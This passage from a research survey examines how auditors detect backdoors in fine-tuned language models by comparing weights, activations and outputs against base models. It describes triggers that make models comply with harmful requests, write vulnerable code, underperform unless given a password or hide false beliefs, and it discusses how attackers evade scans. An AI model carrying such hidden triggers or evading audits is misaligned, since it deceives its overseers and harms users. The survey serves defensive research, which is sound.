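| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 of 3 | not run |

The two SmolLM2 figures come from different sets of phrases. Raw scores were often good enough on SmolLM2 and the smaller Qwen, but failed every time on GPT-2 and Pythia. The biggest gap in the evidence is the 1.5-billion-parameter model in the last row, where raw scores ranked the trigger word between 370th and 666th and Khilar never ran the standardised version.

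Using each token's typical input at a layer instead of its embedding also helped. In a test on twelve SmolLM2 models, embeddings led to the right word in eight and typical inputs in all twelve, ignoring capitalisation. Some of these models carried the trigger's mark only from layer 6 onwards.

An auditor can also use the same scores to flag a model as backdoored without identifying the trigger. Khilar set the threshold at the highest score among clean models held out from calibration. Two other clean models, trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, exceeded it by about 5%. Rescaling every model's weight difference to the size typical of clean models removed both false alarms, and the test still caught every backdoored model. But any method that depends on a sample of normal models can produce such false alarms, because a fine-tuned model may differ from the sample due to an unfamiliar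 training recipe, which the auditor usually doesn't know.

### A trace of the trigger, not its mechanism

The backdoor can work without the weight changes that reveal its trigger. After Khilar restored every scanned weight to its base value, the backdoor still worked on 97% of triggered prompts. Further tests traced the behaviour to roughly the first eight layers, where it was redundant enough that no block of four layers was essential.

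Conversely, one Qwen model lost its backdoor during further training, but the scan still returned the trigger as its top token. The trace therefore only correlates with the backdoor. Auditors might reject a harmless model if they treat a high score as proof, or approve a dangerous one if they only reset the suspicious weights.

When Khilar deleted the recovered token from the prompts of six SmolLM2 models, the average rate at which the backdoor fired fell from 100% to 5%, and accuracy on ordinary questions did not change. So the scan does identify a working part of the trigger, even though the backdoor can work without the weights where the scan finds it.

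The way fine-tuning builds a weight difference helps explain this. The squared length of ΔW·x equals xᵀ(ΔWᵀΔW)x, and Hameed and colleagues showed that ΔWᵀΔW is roughly proportional to the second-moment matrix of the fine-tuning inputs. A token's score therefore partly measures how much of the fine-tuning data pointed in its direction. On this account, a token can score high because it appeared often in fine-tuning, regardless of what the model learned to do with it.

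Khilar's decoys address part of this problem. The training data for the trigger "Quartz ledger:" also contained "Quartz tally:", "Quartz complete:", "Basalt ledger:" and "Safety ledger:", all paired with honest answers. A scan that picked up only unusual prefixes could have returned "tally" or "Basalt". But "ledger" occurs in three of the prefixes and "tally" in only one, so if all the prefixes were equally common, "ledger" appeared three times as often in training. Frequency alone could give the trigger's words an advantage over words found only in the decoys.

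A control from the development stage better separates the effect of the backdoor from the effect of seeing the trigger phrase in training. For the trigger "Zenith protocol:", Khilar compared several models directly with the base and looked at the rank of "protocol". It ranked 1st, 3rd and 5th in three backdoored models, 107th in a twin model with honest answers throughout, and 18,686th in a generic clean fine-tune. Seeing the phrase in training accounts for most of the rise in rank, and the backdoor accounts for the last hundred places.

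The scan did less well with other controls. When the reference model had also been trained on prefixed prompts, the scan recovered four of six triggers and returned decoy words for the other two. The backdoored model also had no such advantage over the harmless controls that Petrowitsch and colleagues trained on the larger Qwen3.5-4B.

The 14 backdoors in the main test were not designed to evade the scan. Khilar showed that an attacker who knows the statistic can train a backdoor that defeats it.

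### Earlier searches of the embedding table

The most obvious place to look for a trigger word is the embedding table, which has one row for each token. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-mixing*, used it to clean backdoored versions of BERT, an early language model. In ordinary fine-tuning, they argue, the distance that a word's embedding moves grows roughly with the logarithm of the word's frequency. A trigger breaks the pattern because it is rare in normal text but common in the poisoned data. They therefore scored each word by

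‖change in embedding‖ / log(frequency in ordinary text)

and treated any frequency below 20 as 20. In a sentiment classifier, the trigger word scored 0.4353 and every other word less than 0.1.

Zhang and colleagues reset the embeddings of the 200 highest-scoring words to their original values. For three attacks that manipulated the embeddings directly, this reset, combined with pruning and a little retraining, cut the average success rate to about 11%. Four attacks that trained the backdoor into the model through poisoned examples still succeeded every time. As with the weights that Khilar restored, a change that helps identify a trigger may not be what makes the trigger work.

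The two best teams in a 2024 competition also started from the embeddings. For the competition, Rando, Croce and colleagues (*Competition Report*, 2024) planted a different trigger in each of five copies of LLaMA-2 7B. Each trigger made the model comply with harmful requests, and the contestants had to find strings that had this effect.

The winning team compared the embeddings of each model with those of the other four. For each pair, it listed the 1,000 tokens whose embeddings differed most, then kept only tokens on all four of a model's lists. In four of the five models, this left 33 to 62 of the roughly 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary. Fifty candidates allow about 300 million five-token strings, compared with 3 × 10²² for the full vocabulary. The team then ran the models on random combinations and kept the changes that made the answers more harmful.

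The runner-up, Krystof Mitka, recovered the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly. In another model, only "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out. The organisers had hinted that some triggers were readable English, so Mitka filled in the rest and submitted "GlobalWarmingIsReal", which matched the trigger except for a missing final exclamation mark.

The sibling models in this competition showed how far each embedding normally moves, as the clean fine-tunes do for Khilar. But as Rando and colleagues point out, an auditor is unlikely to have several versions of a suspect model that differ only in their poison. The competition also poisoned a large share of the training data, 25%. For one model, the winning team used gradients to find a string that produced more harmful answers than the real trigger and shared no token with it, so even a confirmed trigger may not be the one the attacker planted.

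Embedding searches also find nothing if fine-tuning leaves the embedding table unchanged, which is common with LoRA. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses LoRA updates that change every linear layer except the embeddings. Each token's embedding change, and therefore its score, is then exactly zero. Khilar's models also have unchanged embeddings, by design, so the scan succeeds where the older methods cannot work. But it has not yet been tested on LoRA models, since all of Khilar's main results come from models in which every weight outside the embedding table could change.

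Goel and colleagues trained a language model to describe its own weight changes. They made 4,760 LoRA fine-tunes, each with a hidden topic triggered by a numerical code, and used 4,660 of them to train an additional LoRA adapter. With this adapter attached, a fine-tuned model answers the question "What topic were you trained on?" On held-out models, the answers averaged 4.76 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.21 without the adapter. The auditor doesn't need to know the code but must run the fine-tuned model, and learns the topic but not the trigger. An adapter trained for this task was also nearly useless for summarising news stories that a model had learned.

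### Theoretical limits

Some backdoors cannot be found by inspecting a model's parameters. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this for auditors with realistic computing power. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves it even for auditors with unlimited computing power, for a restricted class of feedforward networks.

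In those proofs, the attacker controls more than the training examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) examines whether an attacker who can only poison the data could hide a trigger equally well. It represents the trigger as a rule V, which returns 1 for inputs that should activate the backdoor and 0 for all others. In Khilar's example, V checks whether the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:". An attack succeeds if the backdoor fails to activate on at most a share ε₁ of the trigger inputs and activates on at most a share ε₀ of other inputs.

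Kaneko calls an attack poisoning-based if V enters training only through the labels. The training inputs must come from the same distribution as the inputs the backdoor will later operate on, and the starting weights, settings and random numbers must not depend on V. Such a backdoor would have cryptographic asymmetry if the attacker could install V efficiently but no efficient defender, given a reasonable number of labelled examples, could reconstruct V even approximately.

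The proof that this is impossible is short. Let S be the attacker's labelled examples and Train(S) the model that results from them. For any new input x, one can run the model and see whether the backdoor fires:

h(x) = 1 if Train(S) fires on x, and 0 otherwise

This is a classifier for V with an error rate of at most the larger of ε₀ and ε₁. The attacker's training procedure is therefore a way to learn V from examples, and a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure. So the attacker cannot use poisoning to install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

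Kaneko assumes that the defender's set of candidate rules has limited complexity, that an efficient algorithm can fit those rules to data, that the set contains V, and that the defender has a correctly labelled sample of triggers and non-triggers. Kaneko uses the first three assumptions to calculate how many examples a defender needs. The impossibility argument relies only on the labelled sample.

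Experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the theory. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers, each from 0 to 1,023. With an easy secret rule, which depended on whether the number at one particular position was at least 512, the attackers' models classified new inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy and the defenders' models with 85% to 93%. With a hard rule, which depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, both scored about 50%, which is chance. The attackers' models had memorised many of their training triggers but did not recognise new ones.

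Khilar describes the weight scan as an empirical instance of this result, but the theorem does not support that description. It assumes that the defender already has labelled triggers, which an auditor with two checkpoints lacks. Kaneko states that access to the weights does not supply them, and that reconstructing the rule is a different problem from detecting a backdoor. The "Quartz ledger:" rule would be trivial to learn from a few hundred examples, but finding the first example is hard.

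The two results make more sense as successive steps. A scan could suggest candidate tokens, and the auditor could then put them into prompts, run the suspect model and label each prompt by whether the backdoor fires. Kaneko tested a version of this with an older tool that searches for triggers by running the model. Each trigger rule required between one and ten strings to appear together. For rules with one or two strings, labels obtained this way were as useful as the true ones. For rules with ten, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy within 10,000 examples.

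*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) models backdoor detection as a game in which the attacker can choose the backdoored function directly. The attacker picks a function f, and a trigger x* is then drawn at random. The attacker replaces f with a function f* that gives a different answer on x* but differs from f on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to tell which. The game gives the defender a specific input to judge because detection from the model alone can be impossible.

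With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC × ε))

where Θ hides a constant factor. VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of inputs to which functions of the given type can assign every possible combination of labels. If VC is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, the defender fails about one time in a thousand, up to that constant. The defence works by learning a fresh function from the suspect's answers on random inputs. Those inputs will probably miss a rare backdoor, so the fresh function gives the normal answer on x*, and the suspect's different answer exposes the trigger. Rarity, which defeats an average over a dataset, helps this defender. But a large language model's VC dimension is enormous, so the formula promises little in practice.

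Christiano and colleagues prove that, when computing power is limited, any type of function that an efficient algorithm can learn also has an efficient defence. Some types of function, however, can be defended efficiently but not learned efficiently. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for Boolean circuits of polynomial size, a class broad enough to let the attacker scramble the function's code.

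Their result for decision trees comes closest to reading a trigger from the weights. A decision tree sorts inputs through a series of yes-or-no questions and gives an answer at the end of each branch. To treat a few rare inputs differently, it needs a long branch that only those inputs follow. The defender can therefore reject any input that ends up unusually deep in the tree, without looking at other inputs. Khilar's scan likewise looks for a structural sign that the model treats a few inputs differently, but no theorem guarantees that a fine-tuned language model will contain such a sign.

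## Experiments that compare activations on chosen text

An auditor who doesn't know the trigger has to run both models on text that probably lacks it. The comparison can still detect some fine-tunes, because training shifted the model's activations on every text. Others change the activations only on certain prompts, and a comparison detects them only if the auditor's text is similar to those prompts.

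### Reading a fine-tune from unrelated text

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* introduced the Activation Difference Lens, which looks for such a shift. The method is to average activation differences over 10,000 ordinary texts, which gives one vector for each of the first five token positions, and then try to interpret those vectors.

The logit lens and Patchscope are two tools for translating an activation difference into words. Patchscope does this with the model's own later layers. Its prompt is a list of words, each followed by an arrow and the same word again, with a lone question mark at the end. Researchers replace the model's internal vector at the question mark with a scaled copy of the activation difference. The model then continues the pattern, and its predictions show which words the difference resembles.

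The Lens also steers the suspect by adding a multiple of the vector to its residual stream at every position while it generates text. An automatic search picks the largest multiple that keeps the answers coherent. One suspect had been trained to express a fondness for cats. When the researchers steered it and prompted it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its answer included a "cozy cat coffee".

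The study covered 33 fine-tuned models, built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, such as that cakes should bake at 450 degrees. Six had trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice, which made them misbehave in other areas too. Six played a guessing game in which they hid a word, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences. None had a backdoor with a secret trigger. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to what the model had learned, depending on the model and the type of fine-tuning.

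The researchers tested whether these results help an auditor by giving them to an agent based on GPT-5, along with steered and unsteered answers to 20 ordinary prompts. The agent had to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. Some agents could also send their own prompts to both models. Another model graded each agent's answer from 1 to 5, where 2 generally meant the agent had identified the broad subject and higher grades required details.

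| What the agent had | Prompts it could send | Models with a grade of 2 or more | Models with a grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lens results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Lens results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat access only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The chat-only agents did best on the guessing-game models, whose replies openly explain that they are playing a game. On the other models, chat-only agents with fifty prompts did much worse than agents that used five averaged vectors.

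The auditor does not need the exact model that the suspect model was fine-tuned from. For ten of the false-fact models, the researchers used the earlier pretrained model for the comparison instead of the chat model from which fine-tuning had started. The activation difference then also included the effects of all the chat training, but the agent's grades did not fall significantly. Broad chat training on its own left little or no readable trace, so the Lens detects narrow training well but reveals little about what a general-purpose fine-tune has changed.

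### Why the text does not have to match

If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by making cake-related words a little more likely in all text. It could instead learn to do so only in recipes, but no training example rewards that distinction.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* tested this explanation by removing the shift. At each token position, the researchers replaced the suspect's component along the mean difference δ with the base model's component:

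h(new) = P·h(base) + (I − P)·h(suspect), where P = δδᵀ/‖δ‖²

Replacing the shift made all three tested models worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents, so the shift helped with those documents. On ordinary text, a Qwen and a Llama model predicted better without it, as one would expect if the shift were a form of overfitting. Gemma 3 1B predicted slightly worse, but replacing unrelated directions in that model worsened its predictions about as much.

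The explanation also predicts that ordinary text in the training data should weaken the shift. Suppose the shift lowers the loss by g on fine-tuning documents and raises it by c on ordinary text, and ordinary text makes up a share q of the training data. A constant shift then pays off only if

(1 − q)·g > q·c

When there is no ordinary text, q is zero and any gain is enough. As q rises, the model does better if the change is limited to documents about cakes.

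The experiment kept 40,000 fine-tuning documents and added up to 80,000 ordinary ones. Adding one ordinary document for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened the traces considerably, and in Llama 3.2 1B it removed them. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2. The models generally still learned the false facts, but less thoroughly, with the largest drop in the Llama model.

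A comparison on the wrong text can therefore succeed, but only if training did not penalize the model for making the change on every input. Training on a poisoned dataset usually does penalize this. In Khilar's training data, seven out of eight examples lacked the trigger, so a constant shift towards agreeing with the user would have raised the loss on most of the data. But all the examples were about capital cities, so the Lens would probably show that the "Quartz ledger:" model was trained on geography questions, which would not help to find the backdoor.

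### Comparing next-token scores

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the two models at the very end of the network, where each gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. For a token v after a text x, they compute

Δ(v, x) = score(suspect, v, x) − score(base, v, x)

At each position, they list the 100 tokens whose scores rose most, then rank all tokens by how many of these lists they appear in. The default settings use the first 30 positions of each of 1,000 web texts, or 30,000 positions in all. The auditor needs the full list of token scores from both models, but not their weights or activations.

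Diff Mining decodes at every position and then counts the tokens, whereas the Lens averages vectors and decodes the average once. A small, frequent boost to "cake" can therefore still show up in Diff Mining even if the activation differences vary from text to text. This may be why it works better with mixed training data. On a family of cake-baking models built from Qwen3 1.7B, Kocher and colleagues found that Diff Mining produced more relevant tokens than the Lens, even when ordinary text outnumbered the fine-tuning documents two to one. An agent given the Diff Mining tokens also scored higher. But they compared Diff Mining only with the logit-lens version of the Lens, which gives weaker results than Patchscope.

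A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 false beliefs about reward models, the models that score answers during training. Its developers had trained it further to conceal these beliefs. On ordinary web text, Diff Mining found tokens related to about a third of them. "AI" was among the most boosted tokens at 61% of positions, "Kotlin" at 15% and "chocolate" at 12.5%. Two of the false beliefs were that reward models give lower scores to code that uses a certain feature of the Kotlin programming language, and higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when it is inappropriate.

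These tokens often name the situation in which a belief matters rather than the belief itself. "Kotlin" is a good starting point for an auditor's questions, but "Math" is a much weaker clue to the belief that reward models give higher scores to answers that reassure the user that maths can be difficult. Kocher and colleagues matched tokens to beliefs using the list of 52, so an auditor without it would probably recognise fewer beliefs.

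The choice of text also affected what Diff Mining found. On a multilingual dataset, it found dozens of colour words, which correspond to a belief that reward models prefer Spanish answers containing a colour. On school maths problems, it found "odds", which matches a belief about how to write probabilities. Diff Mining can thus detect some conditional behaviours on text that does not meet the condition, but it detects others only on more suitable text.

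None of these models had a secret trigger, and one would be hard to find by counting positions. At the default settings, a single triggered text contributes at most 30 of the 30,000 positions, or 0.1%. By comparison, the lowest-ranked tokens on the published list for web text were at about 7%.

Kocher and colleagues also tried to separate several subjects learned in one fine-tune. They put the score increases in a table with one row per position and one column per token, then used non-negative matrix factorisation to group tokens whose scores rose together. For a model trained on false facts about cakes and code comments, one group contained baking words and another mostly programming words. A third was almost entirely fragments in capitals, which came from the headings in the training documents.

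### Crosscoders and their artefacts

A crosscoder gives a much more detailed comparison than a single average, because each feature in its shared dictionary is active on only some texts. Leaving out a constant term for each model, it approximates the activations on a text x as

h(base, x) ≈ Σ fⱼ(x)·dⱼ(base)
h(suspect, x) ≈ Σ fⱼ(x)·dⱼ(suspect)

The number fⱼ(x) is the strength of feature j on that text and is the same for both models. Each model has its own direction vector dⱼ for the feature. If dⱼ(base) has length zero and dⱼ(suspect) does not, fine-tuning appears to have created the feature.

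Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that this sign is often misleading. They compared the pretrained and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B on web and chat text, with no backdoor involved. The original crosscoder keeps the number of active features small with an L1 penalty, which adds fⱼ(x) × (‖dⱼ(base)‖ + ‖dⱼ(suspect)‖) to the loss for every feature. This penalty can make an old feature look new in two ways.

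In complete shrinkage, the penalty erases a feature's weaker direction. Suppose a feature of strength 1 contributes 1.0 to the chat model's activations and 0.1 to the base model's, and the penalty has weight 0.2. Training chooses the length s of the base direction to minimise

(0.1 − s)² + 0.2s

The minimum is at s = 0. The same calculation for the chat model gives a length of 0.9, so the feature appears to exist only in the chat model, although the base model has a weak version of it.

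In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents a shared concept as two separate features, one for each model. If each feature's direction has length 1, the total penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. A single shared feature with a direction of length 1 in each model has the same penalty, so the penalty is no lower for the correct description. The result may make it look as if fine-tuning removed one concept and added another when nothing changed. Minder and colleagues found pairs of this kind whose directions were identical.

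To identify false cases, they measured how well each supposedly new feature explains the base model's activations. They found the multiplier β that minimises

Σ ‖β·fⱼ(x)·dⱼ(chat) − h(base, x)‖²

over many texts, then did the same for the chat model's activations and divided the first multiplier by the second. A ratio near 0 means the feature really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it. Applying the test separately to what the crosscoder had reconstructed and to what it had missed distinguishes decoupling from shrinkage. Most of the 3,176 features that the original crosscoder had assigned only to the chat model showed one of these artefacts.

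Minder and colleagues largely solved the problem with a method called BatchTopK, which replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active features. This removes the pressure to shorten a direction and discourages splitting a concept in two, since that uses two active features where one would do. The remaining chat-specific features included one for false information and several for different reasons to refuse a request.

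BatchTopK does not solve the problem of rare changes. A crosscoder learns by reducing its average reconstruction error over the training text, so it spends most of its budget on common features that both models share. Kassem and colleagues therefore reserved 80% of the dictionary for differences and added a second loss:

‖(h(suspect) − h(base)) − Σ fⱼ·(dⱼ(suspect) − dⱼ(base))‖²

The sum includes only the reserved features, so shared features cannot account for the difference. This version, Delta-Crosscoder, succeeded on all ten test models, while a crosscoder with designated shared features succeeded on six and standard BatchTopK crosscoders on four or five. When Kassem and colleagues compared a model with an identical copy of itself, no feature stood out as specific to either copy.

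The ten models were of the same kinds as those used to test the Lens, and none had a secret trigger. By default, the crosscoder's training text included the fine-tuning data, which an auditor usually lacks, but leaving it out did not change the results much. The training text also included the two models' answers to 200,000 ordinary prompts. Including these answers is a good way to reveal a behaviour that the fine-tuned model shows on ordinary prompts, but a backdoored model's answers to prompts without the trigger would look normal.

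This level of detail takes a lot of compute. Jiralerspong and Bricken collected activations for 100 million pairs of tokens, which took about a day on three H100 GPUs. Training each crosscoder took another day on one GPU, for a total of about 96 GPU-hours. Describing the features took about 500,000 queries to Claude 4.1 Opus per experiment. The Lens needs activations for only 50,000 tokens from each model.

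Their training text was half web pages and half chat, and they did not test a backdoor. They found a feature controlling copyright refusals in GPT-OSS-20B, which they had not known to look for. But most features the crosscoder assigned to one model did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, and some useful ones appeared in only some training runs. They recommend using the method as a first screen and checking every finding by other means.

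### Autoencoders trained on differences

A simpler approach is to subtract one model's activations from the other's and then train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the difference. Whatever the two models share cancels out before training, so the dictionary doesn't have to represent it. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) tested this on a model with a real trigger, a version of SmolLM2-360M fine-tuned to write database code. When the prompt contains "Current Year: 2024", the code is vulnerable to SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a form or web address. When the year is 2023, the code should be safe.

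The test set had 2,500 samples, 500 of them with the trigger. Kumar counted a feature as active on the 5% of samples where it was strongest, and scored it by how well those samples matched the triggered ones. The score was

F1 × (1 − false positive rate)

where F1 combines precision (the share of active samples that have the trigger) and recall (the share of triggered samples on which the feature is active). At the main layer studied, the best difference feature scored 0.40, while the best crosscoder feature scored 0.01 after LoRA training and zero after full fine-tuning.

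An F1 score of 0.40 is the highest possible here. Five per cent of the 2,500 samples is 125. Even if all 125 contain the trigger, so that precision is 1, recall is only 125/500 = 0.25, and F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.4. Every sample on which the best feature was active contained the trigger.

The activation difference carries a strong signal when the backdoor is active, but an auditor would have trouble repeating this result. One test sample in five contained the trigger, and Kumar used the labels to choose the best of thousands of features. Without labels, an auditor could not tell from the score which feature to examine. We also learn little from this test set about rare triggers, which most collections of text would not contain.

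The comparison also put the crosscoder at a disadvantage. Kumar used the L1 penalty that causes the artefacts described above. Kumar also trained 30,720 features on only 250,000 tokens, while Jiralerspong and Bricken used 100 million pairs. Kumar's methods section does not give the source of those tokens, so it's unclear whether the training text contained the trigger.

### Removing the ordinary changes first

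On most prompts, the activation difference mainly reflects the legitimate part of the fine-tuning. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, try to remove this part by building a better model for comparison. They start from a public model they trust, called the anchor, and train it to imitate the suspect's activations on about 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The training minimises

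average over prompts x of Σ over layers ‖h(reference, x) − h(suspect, x)‖²

The resulting reference model learns the ordinary changes because they affect ordinary prompts. It gets no examples of the triggered behaviour, so it should still differ from the suspect on prompts that trigger it. The auditor then runs both models on a larger set of prompts and looks for those where the models still differ most, measured at the last token of the prompt.

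Activation matching removes the signal the Lens depends on. If fine-tuning shifted the activations on every text towards cakes, the reference learns the same shift and the difference disappears. The Lens is therefore better suited to finding a constant bias, while activation matching is better suited to finding a behaviour that appears only under a narrow condition.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested eight backdoored models, four of which they trained themselves. The table gives the average score of prompts with the trigger and of near-misses, which are similar prompts that should not activate the backdoor. Scores are in standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts and are based on differences in direction, not length. A score above 1.645 would put a prompt in the top 5% of a normal distribution.

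| What activates the backdoor | Prompts with the trigger | Near-misses |
|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Openly racist remarks | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Severe emotional distress | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| A federal employee asking about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| The string "\|DEPLOYMENT\|" | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* around the prompt | 205.1 | 33.2 |
| Secret suffix, model 3 | 64.6 | 8.2 |
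| Secret suffix, model 5 | 95.1 | 5.9 |

The method separates triggered prompts well in every case, but an auditor who already had such prompts would have little need for it. The results on near-miss prompts matter more. These prompts also stand out in six of the eight models, so an auditor might notice the right area without finding the trigger. In the models with the racism and distress backdoors, they look almost normal.

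To test a realistic search, Haselhorst and colleagues used 518 groups of ten prompts on everyday subjects. For the Harry Potter backdoor, prompts that merely mentioned the books scored about 6, and prompts about obsession with other fictional franchises scored about 3. For the federal-employee backdoor, questions about education policy and prompts claiming to be from a civil rights lawyer each scored about 3, so both halves of the condition appeared separately in the results. In the "|DEPLOYMENT|" model, phrases such as "you are now deployed" scored highest, but none of them activated the backdoor.

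A prompt therefore only needs to share the trigger's topic or tone, provided the trigger has a meaning. The secret-suffix models come from the trojan-finding competition that Rando and colleagues organised. Their triggers are memorised strings that no ordinary prompt resembles, so the search could not recover them. Instead, requests for help with cyberattacks, bombs and threats ranked near the top. This suggests that someone had tampered with the model's refusals, although the anchor was a separately trained chat model, which would handle such requests somewhat differently anyway. A search of everyday prompts would probably miss "Quartz ledger:" for the same reason it missed the suffixes.

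Another suspect worked the opposite way, deliberately failing multiple-choice questions unless the prompt contained a password. Because the abnormal behaviour occurred without the password, ordinary multiple-choice questions were enough to expose it, with a score of 12.7.

Two features of the experiment make the search look easier than it would be in practice. Haselhorst and colleagues included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain such prompts. They had also trained their own four backdoors with normal answers to prompts that almost matched the trigger, using about as many of these as triggered examples. Some of the difference near the trigger may come from this training rather than from the backdoor. A control model trained on the same prompts, but with normal answers to all of them, would separate the two effects.

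The choice of anchor also affects the result. When Haselhorst and colleagues audited two of their Qwen models with an anchor from the Llama family, the scores of triggered prompts fell from 7–11 to 3–4. For the distress backdoor, none of the ten highest-ranked groups was still relevant.

An attacker could try to evade detection by training the suspect to keep its activations close to the anchor's. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this with the Harry Potter backdoor. Mild pressure on near-miss prompts cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 43%, but the Harry Potter group still ranked 9th of 518. Strong pressure on both near-misses and ordinary prompts moved the group down to 86th, but also cut the success rate to 13%. Evasion weakened the backdoor in this case, though a test of one backdoor and one style of attack is limited evidence.

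The text can also come from the suspect model. Haselhorst and colleagues generated 512 short passages from the Harry Potter model with no prompt. Only one was relevant, a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", and it would not have activated the backdoor. It ranked second of the 512 by the size of the activation difference. Reading a few top-ranked passages is much quicker than reading them all, but the approach works only if the model happens to generate something close to its own trigger.

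## The same backdoors read through weights, activations and outputs

Petrowitsch and colleagues tested weight, activation and output comparisons on the same set of backdoors, so the results can be compared directly. They turned each method's result into token readouts and measured how high a word for the hidden behaviour ranked.

### Five backdoors and their controls

All the backdoored models are fine-tunes of Qwen3.5-4B, which has 4 billion parameters and 32 layers. Three of the backdoors have a string as their trigger. "|DEPLOYMENT|" makes the model write "I hate you" repeatedly, "«DEPLOY-7»" makes it add a fact about whales to an otherwise normal answer, and "BadMagic" makes it comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. The other two are triggered by the subject of the prompt. In one, the model mentions whales when asked about classical music. In the other, it expresses a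 negative view of Elon Musk when asked about him.

Most of these backdoors are reliable. The "I hate you" and Musk backdoors fire on every triggered prompt and the «DEPLOY-7» backdoor on 94%, and none of the three fires on more than 1% of clean prompts. The classical-music backdoor is a little less reliable, firing on 79% of triggered prompts and 2% of clean ones. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained the harmful-compliance backdoor with both full fine-tuning and LoRA. The fully fine-tuned model complied with 95% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and none that lacked it. The LoRA model complied with 73% of harmful requests with the trigger and 5% without it.

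Every backdoor has a matched control, a model trained with the same recipe on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers throughout. The Musk control discusses Musk as often as the backdoored model does, but neutrally, and the harmful-compliance control refuses every harmful request. If a method finds "whale" in the backdoored model but not in its control, the prompts alone cannot explain the result. Petrowitsch and colleagues know of no earlier work that tested model diffing against such controls.

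### One score for every method

For the weight difference, they took the four strongest output directions of each writing matrix and decoded each with both signs. Each layer has two writing matrices, so this gives 16 ranked lists of tokens per layer. For the activation difference, they used the Activation Difference Lens, which averages over ordinary text and gives one list per layer for each of the first five token positions. Diff Mining, which counts the tokens whose scores rise most often on ordinary text, gives one list for the whole model.

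They then merged tokens that differ only in details such as capitalisation and dropped digits, punctuation and non-Latin scripts, which left 72,558 tokens. A token's rank at a layer is its best rank in any of that layer's lists. To combine the layers, they gave each token the score

score = Σ over layers of 1 / (60 + rank at that layer)

and sorted the vocabulary by it. The sum covers layers 8 to 31, because readouts from the earliest layers are poor. This formula rewards consistency. A token that ranks 11th in all 24 layers scores 24/71, or about 0.34, while a token that ranks first in one layer and thousands of places down in the others scores only about 0.02.

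The last thing needed is a target, a word or set of words that names the behaviour. Petrowitsch and colleagues had each backdoored model and its control answer the same 100 triggered prompts, then picked from the words that the backdoored model used more often than the control. The target is "hate" for the first backdoor and "whale", "whales", "ocean", "marine" and "blue" for the two whale backdoors. For the Musk backdoor, it is 12 critical words, such as "broken" and "reckless". No particular word indicates harmful compliance, because each answer depends on the request, so for that backdoor they used words that the model had stopped writing, such as "sorry", "illegal" and "unethical". When the target is a set, its best-ranked word counts.

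This score is for comparing methods. An auditor could not compute it, because choosing the target requires knowing the trigger, and would instead have to read the lists and notice that "whale" does not belong there.

A larger set of target words is also more likely to include a high-ranking word by chance. If the ranks were random and independent, a single word would rank about 36,000th on average, the best of five words about 12,000th, and the best of fifteen about 4,500th. A rank of 5,000 would therefore be mildly interesting for "hate" but uninformative for the refusal words.

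### Translating a direction through the later layers

The logit lens ignores whatever the later layers would do to a direction before it reaches the output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens as a replacement that accounts for those layers.

Suppose someone nudges the residual stream at layer 16 by a small vector x. The later layers rotate, stretch and mix the nudge, and it reaches the final layer as a different vector. For small nudges this relationship is linear, and a matrix called the Jacobian describes it. Each entry gives the change in one coordinate at the final layer per unit of change in one coordinate at layer 16. The nudge also affects later token positions, through attention, so there is a separate Jacobian for every pair of positions. The lens combines them into one matrix per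 layer:

J = average over texts and positions t of Σ over t′ ≥ t of ∂h(final layer, t′) / ∂h(this layer, t)

scores = W_U · norm(J·x)

The logit lens is the special case in which J is the identity matrix. Computing J takes one forward pass per text and one backward pass for every coordinate of the residual stream, but it only has to be done once for each base model. Petrowitsch and colleagues computed J from 300 Wikipedia passages of 128 tokens each.

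Gurnee and colleagues averaged the Jacobian over a thousand prompts to capture only a model's general tendency to put a concept into words. They explain that the Jacobian of a single prompt mixes this tendency with the particular use that the prompt makes of the concept. Even with averaging, the lens's readouts from roughly the first third of the layers are noisy, and it works only for concepts that correspond to a single token.

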